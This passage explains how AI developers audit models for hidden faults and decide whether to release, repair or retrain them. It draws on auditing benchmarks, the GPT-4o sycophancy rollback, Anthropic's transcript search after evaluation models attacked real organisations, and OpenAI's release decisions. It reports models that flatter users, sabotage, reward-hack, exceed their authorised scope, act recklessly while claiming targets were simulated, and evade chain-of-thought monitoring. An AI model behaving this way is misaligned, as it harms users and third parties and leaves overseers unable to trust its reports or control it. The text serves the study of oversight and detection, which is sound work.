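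### Automated auditors

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. LLM agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can measure how often they succeed.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested agents on the same game and on models with other planted behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours that it would not readily admit to, and gave an agent ten guesses per model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) set the task of distinguishing three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from two harmless ones.

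| Auditor | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One investigating agent | The hidden objective | 13% of attempts |
| Many agents with pooled findings | The hidden objective | 42% of attempts |
| Agent holding hundreds of conversations | Ten planted behaviours | 7 of 10 |
| AuditBench agent, chat only | 56 models | 35.5% of attempts |
| AuditBench agent, best extra tool | 56 models | 58.0% of attempts |
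| Automated audit alone | Three saboteurs | 1 of 3 |
| Automated audit and a human | Three saboteurs | 3 of 3 |

Pooling helped in the hidden-objective game because a single agent often fixed on an early idea. Winning depended on interpretability tools and searches of the training data. The 42% may somewhat overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic also used the game to develop them. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that the behaviours missed in the ten-behaviour test included writing code to fit specific test cases, a common form of reward hacking.

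In AuditBench, the best tool used another model to generate many varied openings for the model being audited to complete. Tools for examining the model's internals were less useful, and one of them, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence that the auditing agent ignored, couldn't separate from noise, or failed to turn into a correct guess. A tool that works well in a demonstration may therefore add little to an actual audit.

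The sabotage test also shows how summaries can hide a fault. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with scores and short descriptions, and the scores and descriptions almost always flagged the sabotage where it occurred. But two of the three saboteurs had average scores no worse than the harmless models', and the overall report didn't mention the sabotage. The human auditor found it within two hours by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Audit reports should therefore include the worst individual cases alongside any average.

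The results of automated audits also depend on how realistic their scenarios are. Anthropic measured how often an LLM judge mistook an auditor's invented conversation for the real one when shown both. In reward-hacking scenarios, giving the auditor real instructions, tools and code raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an auditor draws out of a model can depend on the material the auditor has, so a low score may partly reflect an unconvincing test.

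### What planted faults can show

When researchers plant a fault themselves, they know what an audit should find, so they can measure its recall, compare tools fairly and identify a gap if the audit misses the fault. They can also use planted faults to validate a measurement. Højmark and colleagues trained three models to defer to the user, the grader or the company's leadership, and confirmed on short programming tasks that their test for reward-seeking picked out the right one each time.

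Success at finding planted faults is weaker evidence that a method will find accidental ones. Confident learning, for example, found most planted label errors but only about a third of real ones. Xiao and Aranguri cite evidence that planted behaviours can also be easier to detect, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour leaves unusually strong traces in its activations. Detection also depends on how researchers plant the behaviour. With its best tool, the AuditBench agent identified more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from written descriptions, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations.

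An accidental fault may not have a concentrated cause. Nautiyal cites a study in which flattery was spread so widely through a preference dataset that filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the data. Nautiyal's own test deliberately used a concentrated cause so that there would be something definite to find.

In other ways, planted faults are harder to find. The game's model had been trained to hide its fault, while GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins openly in ordinary chats. OpenAI had difficulty deciding that the goblins deserved an investigation, and a game that asks people to find a hidden fault can't test that decision. Including harmless models, as Treutlein and colleagues did, at least shows whether auditors raise false alarms. A company can go further by planting a fault without telling its regular reviewers, then recording how long it takes before anyone asks about it.

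## Deciding whether to release, correct or retrain

Once someone finds or suspects a fault, managers have to decide whether to release the model anyway, repair it or retrain it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, even though some of its testers had doubts. The company withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

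### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

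| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, using fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt the model was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives more detail, based on interviews with over 40 current and former employees. The candidate version that did best in the A/B test, out of many that engineers had made, also made users more likely to come back each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought this version was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

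The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI chose to launch because of the good results with users, and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

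### Good results from the wrong tests

OpenAI satisficed when it accepted passing results on the available tests as enough, even though none of them measured the fault that testers suspected. In the cost comparison from the first section, r, the chance of catching the error, was close to zero however many of these tests OpenAI ran.

A test result is evidence about a fault only if the fault would change the result. Suppose the testers' unease put the chance of serious sycophancy at 30%. If 95% of models pass a maths test whether or not they flatter people, a pass leaves the chance at 30%. The A/B test could even point the other way. If sycophantic models win such tests 80% of the time and other models win 50%, a win raises the chance of sycophancy to

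0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.41

These numbers are invented, but people do tend to like flattery, so the result that reassured OpenAI may have been a reason for more concern. Both the new reward and the A/B test relied on users' approval, so a fault that users approved of could get past them.

This doesn't mean an uneasy tester should be able to stop every launch, since staff may feel uneasy about good models too, and outsiders don't know how often their hunches are right. But OpenAI could have tested this hunch by giving the old and new models messages in which the user proposes a bad idea, then counting how often each model approves. If approval had risen from 20% to 40%, about 80 messages would have given an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022. After the launch, a user tried a similar message about a "soggy cereal cafe", and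 the model replied that the idea had potential.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also promised to improve its offline and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional trial phase for some updates, and announce small changes more fully.

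OpenAI clearly carried out the first promise. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that responses were scored for sycophancy and the score was used as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

The model may partly have learned to write whatever the scorer rates highly, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the same scorer in training and testing. The results from real conversations make it less likely that the model had only learned to handle a fixed set of messages, but those results could still reflect the scorer's mistakes. Later that year, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

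In September 2026, OpenAI also held back a model because of its behaviour. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. Unlike in 2025, OpenAI had numbers to support its concern, because the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). We still don't know what OpenAI would do if the tests looked good and only the testers objected.

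The commercial pressure hasn't gone away either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Estimating how far an error reaches

If the emissions company finds out after release that the reference solution of 523 is wrong, it first needs to work out how many training episodes used that page, which models learned from them, and which customers relied on the answers. Then it should look for other errors with the same cause. If a labeller accepted 523 because it appeared on screen as a suggestion, every reference solution that began as a suggestion is suspect, and so is any dataset that the affected models have since helped to label.

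Earlier models need checking too, especially if the company plans to restore one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored in April 2025 was also too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The reporters later found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases can't show how much harm the restored version did, but they suggest returning to it did not remove the danger.

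### How a search of 141,000 transcripts missed a case

Anthropic's search for security incidents in 2026 shows how hard it can be to find earlier cases. The fault was in how Anthropic tested its models, not in the training data or rewards, but the same problems arise in any large search of records.

The tests were cybersecurity exercises in which a model tries to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on in some exercises built by an outside partner, and the models attacked real organisations.

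Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, and covered 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, staff had found three incidents involving six runs.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The first search, which relied on an AI agent to save time, had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for an outside review.

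The recall of a search depends on two things:

recall = share of cases in the records searched × share of those cases detected

If a quarter of the cases are outside the records searched, even a perfect review can't achieve recall above 75%. Anthropic therefore widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from RL environments and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed.

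The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check, like passing gold items, but four is a small sample. A search that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones, because Anthropic knew what they looked like.

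A separate test shows how an LLM can overlook an incident while reading about it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site while repeatedly claiming in its chain of thought that everything was simulated. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of its actions, but about 50% when researchers removed the chain of thought. The opposite happened with another model, and the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it caused. It therefore makes sense to run such a search both with and without the chain of thought.

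The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale. It also notes that companies have to report incidents only once they know about them, which gives companies a reason not to look too hard.

A company with less money can start with the transcripts that the cause could have affected, then check a random sample of the rest. All four incidents happened in exercises from the same partner, so testing each of that partner's environments for an open connection could have led staff to the right transcripts.

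### Choosing a repair

Before choosing a repair, the team should test its explanation of the fault. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed the targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. It now thought the models had disregarded evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly.

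Part of the new evidence came from rerunning the models from chosen points with altered information. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It acted against the company in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate, to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Clear limits on what this model was allowed to attack would therefore have helped far more than making real targets easier to recognise.

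The GPT-4o case shows the main options for a model that people are already using:

| Repair | Timing for GPT-4o | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Two days after the rollout ended | Less effect than further training |
| Restore an earlier version | Began on the third day and took about 24 hours | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Train a new model | GPT-5 replaced it in August | Slow, and can introduce new faults |

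A quick patch can limit the harm while the team works on a better repair. The emissions company could tell customers to check Scope 3 figures while it corrects the reference solution. It could then retrain only if the model still misreads similar tables.

The company should tell affected people before it has a full explanation. Within three days of finding the incidents, Anthropic notified the three organisations it then knew about, although it could initially reach only two of them. Two of the three had not noticed the activity themselves. An early notice should separate what happened from the suspected cause, which may turn out to be wrong.

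### Keeping the test separate from the repair

If the team trains the model on the examples that revealed a fault, the model may learn the right answers to those examples without losing the fault. Even without that training, if the team tries many repairs and picks the one that scores best on the same test, that repair will look better than it is. Suppose a model fails 20% of 100 test questions, and the team tries 20 repairs that have no real effect. If chance affects each result independently, the best repair will appear to reduce the failure rate to about 13%.

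The team should therefore develop the repair on one set of examples and keep another for a final check. It should put all examples of the same type in one set, because two rewordings of one question are not really separate. For the emissions model, this means using some table layouts only in the final check.

When Anthropic studied the tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, it tested models on simulated scenarios kept out of training. It had trained a copy of Mythos 5 on additional tasks that teach appropriate limits, including impossible ones that reward a model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model and 5.2 for the half-trained copy from which both started. This suggests that the extra tasks taught something more general, although the comparison relies on single training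 runs.

The original test can still show whether an old fault has returned. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes retesting the model with previously discovered ways of getting round its safety training and running new automated attacks. The old attacks alone would show only that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about.

### Who can block a release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording allows for decisions that neither group examines.

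Jackson gives OpenAI credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The argument makes sense because the company bears only part of the harm from a bad release. But an outside authority would need access to the company's evidence and enough expertise to judge it.

Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, gives some idea of the access required. METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. In July, Anthropic had also mentioned letting METR run the relevant models, which would allow METR to repeat experiments such as the reruns.

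Reviewers need broad access because a company may not know which records are relevant. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was collecting transcripts for METR. Reviewers also need the reasons behind a company's conclusions. In Redwood's review, OpenAI's staff could not share some of these reasons. To judge a launch, reviewers should see the testers' comments as well as the scores, because scores can look good even when a model has problems, as GPT-4o's did.

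### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act (2024) will set a data standard for AI systems classed as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. It requires the data used for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also have suitable procedures for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, and for checking it for harmful biases and gaps.

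The European Commission's original proposal required data to be free of errors, a standard hardly any large dataset could meet. The final wording allows some errors but sets no maximum rate. A developer that has measured its error rate on a random sample, and can explain why further checks weren't worthwhile, should find it easier to defend its data than one that only reports high agreement between labellers.

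A 2026 amendment postponed these requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Article 10 would probably not have prevented the GPT-4o release, because a general chatbot is not automatically high-risk and the main problem was how OpenAI combined its rewards.

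### When to release with a known fault

There are good arguments for releasing an imperfect model, since delays and safeguards are expensive. In the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家 says OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got round network restrictions in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

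Repairs can also cause new problems. When LLMs repaired coding tests in Rajan's audit, most of the new tests rejected the correct solution. OpenAI's head of safety systems told CBS News that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up too easily. Some users found GPT-5 cold after OpenAI made it less flattering.

These arguments are strongest when the team has measured the fault with a test that could have shown it to be serious, the harm is small and reversible, and the team can withdraw the model quickly. They are weaker if the fault can spread to later models or make other faults harder to find.

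Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 shows what can go wrong when the test is too weak. One version had trained on early tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits. Staff suspected these tasks of making it lazy. The other version had not trained on them, and employees found it much more usable. This second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. It no longer thinks they were a particular cause of laziness, and believes removing them probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. In a later simulated exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. The exercise was designed to provoke such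 behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

A difference within normal variation may still be large enough to matter. Suppose one version of a model fails 10% of 500 scenarios and a second fails 12%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from the second version being about 2 points better to about 6 points worse, and variation between training runs would widen it. Medical researchers handle this with a *non-inferiority test*, in which they decide beforehand how much worse a new treatment may be. If the team had set a limit of 3 points, the second version would not pass, because the interval includes declines of up to about 6 points. The team would need to test more scenarios or choose a different model.

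GPT-6 Astra is a harder case because its known fault makes other faults harder to detect. Before releasing it in September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the model controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor and was less likely to write down incriminating information. When told to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had measured this weakness, found the model better behaved overall, and added monitoring to all external uses that involve tools. But those monitors rely partly on the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs ways of auditing models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.
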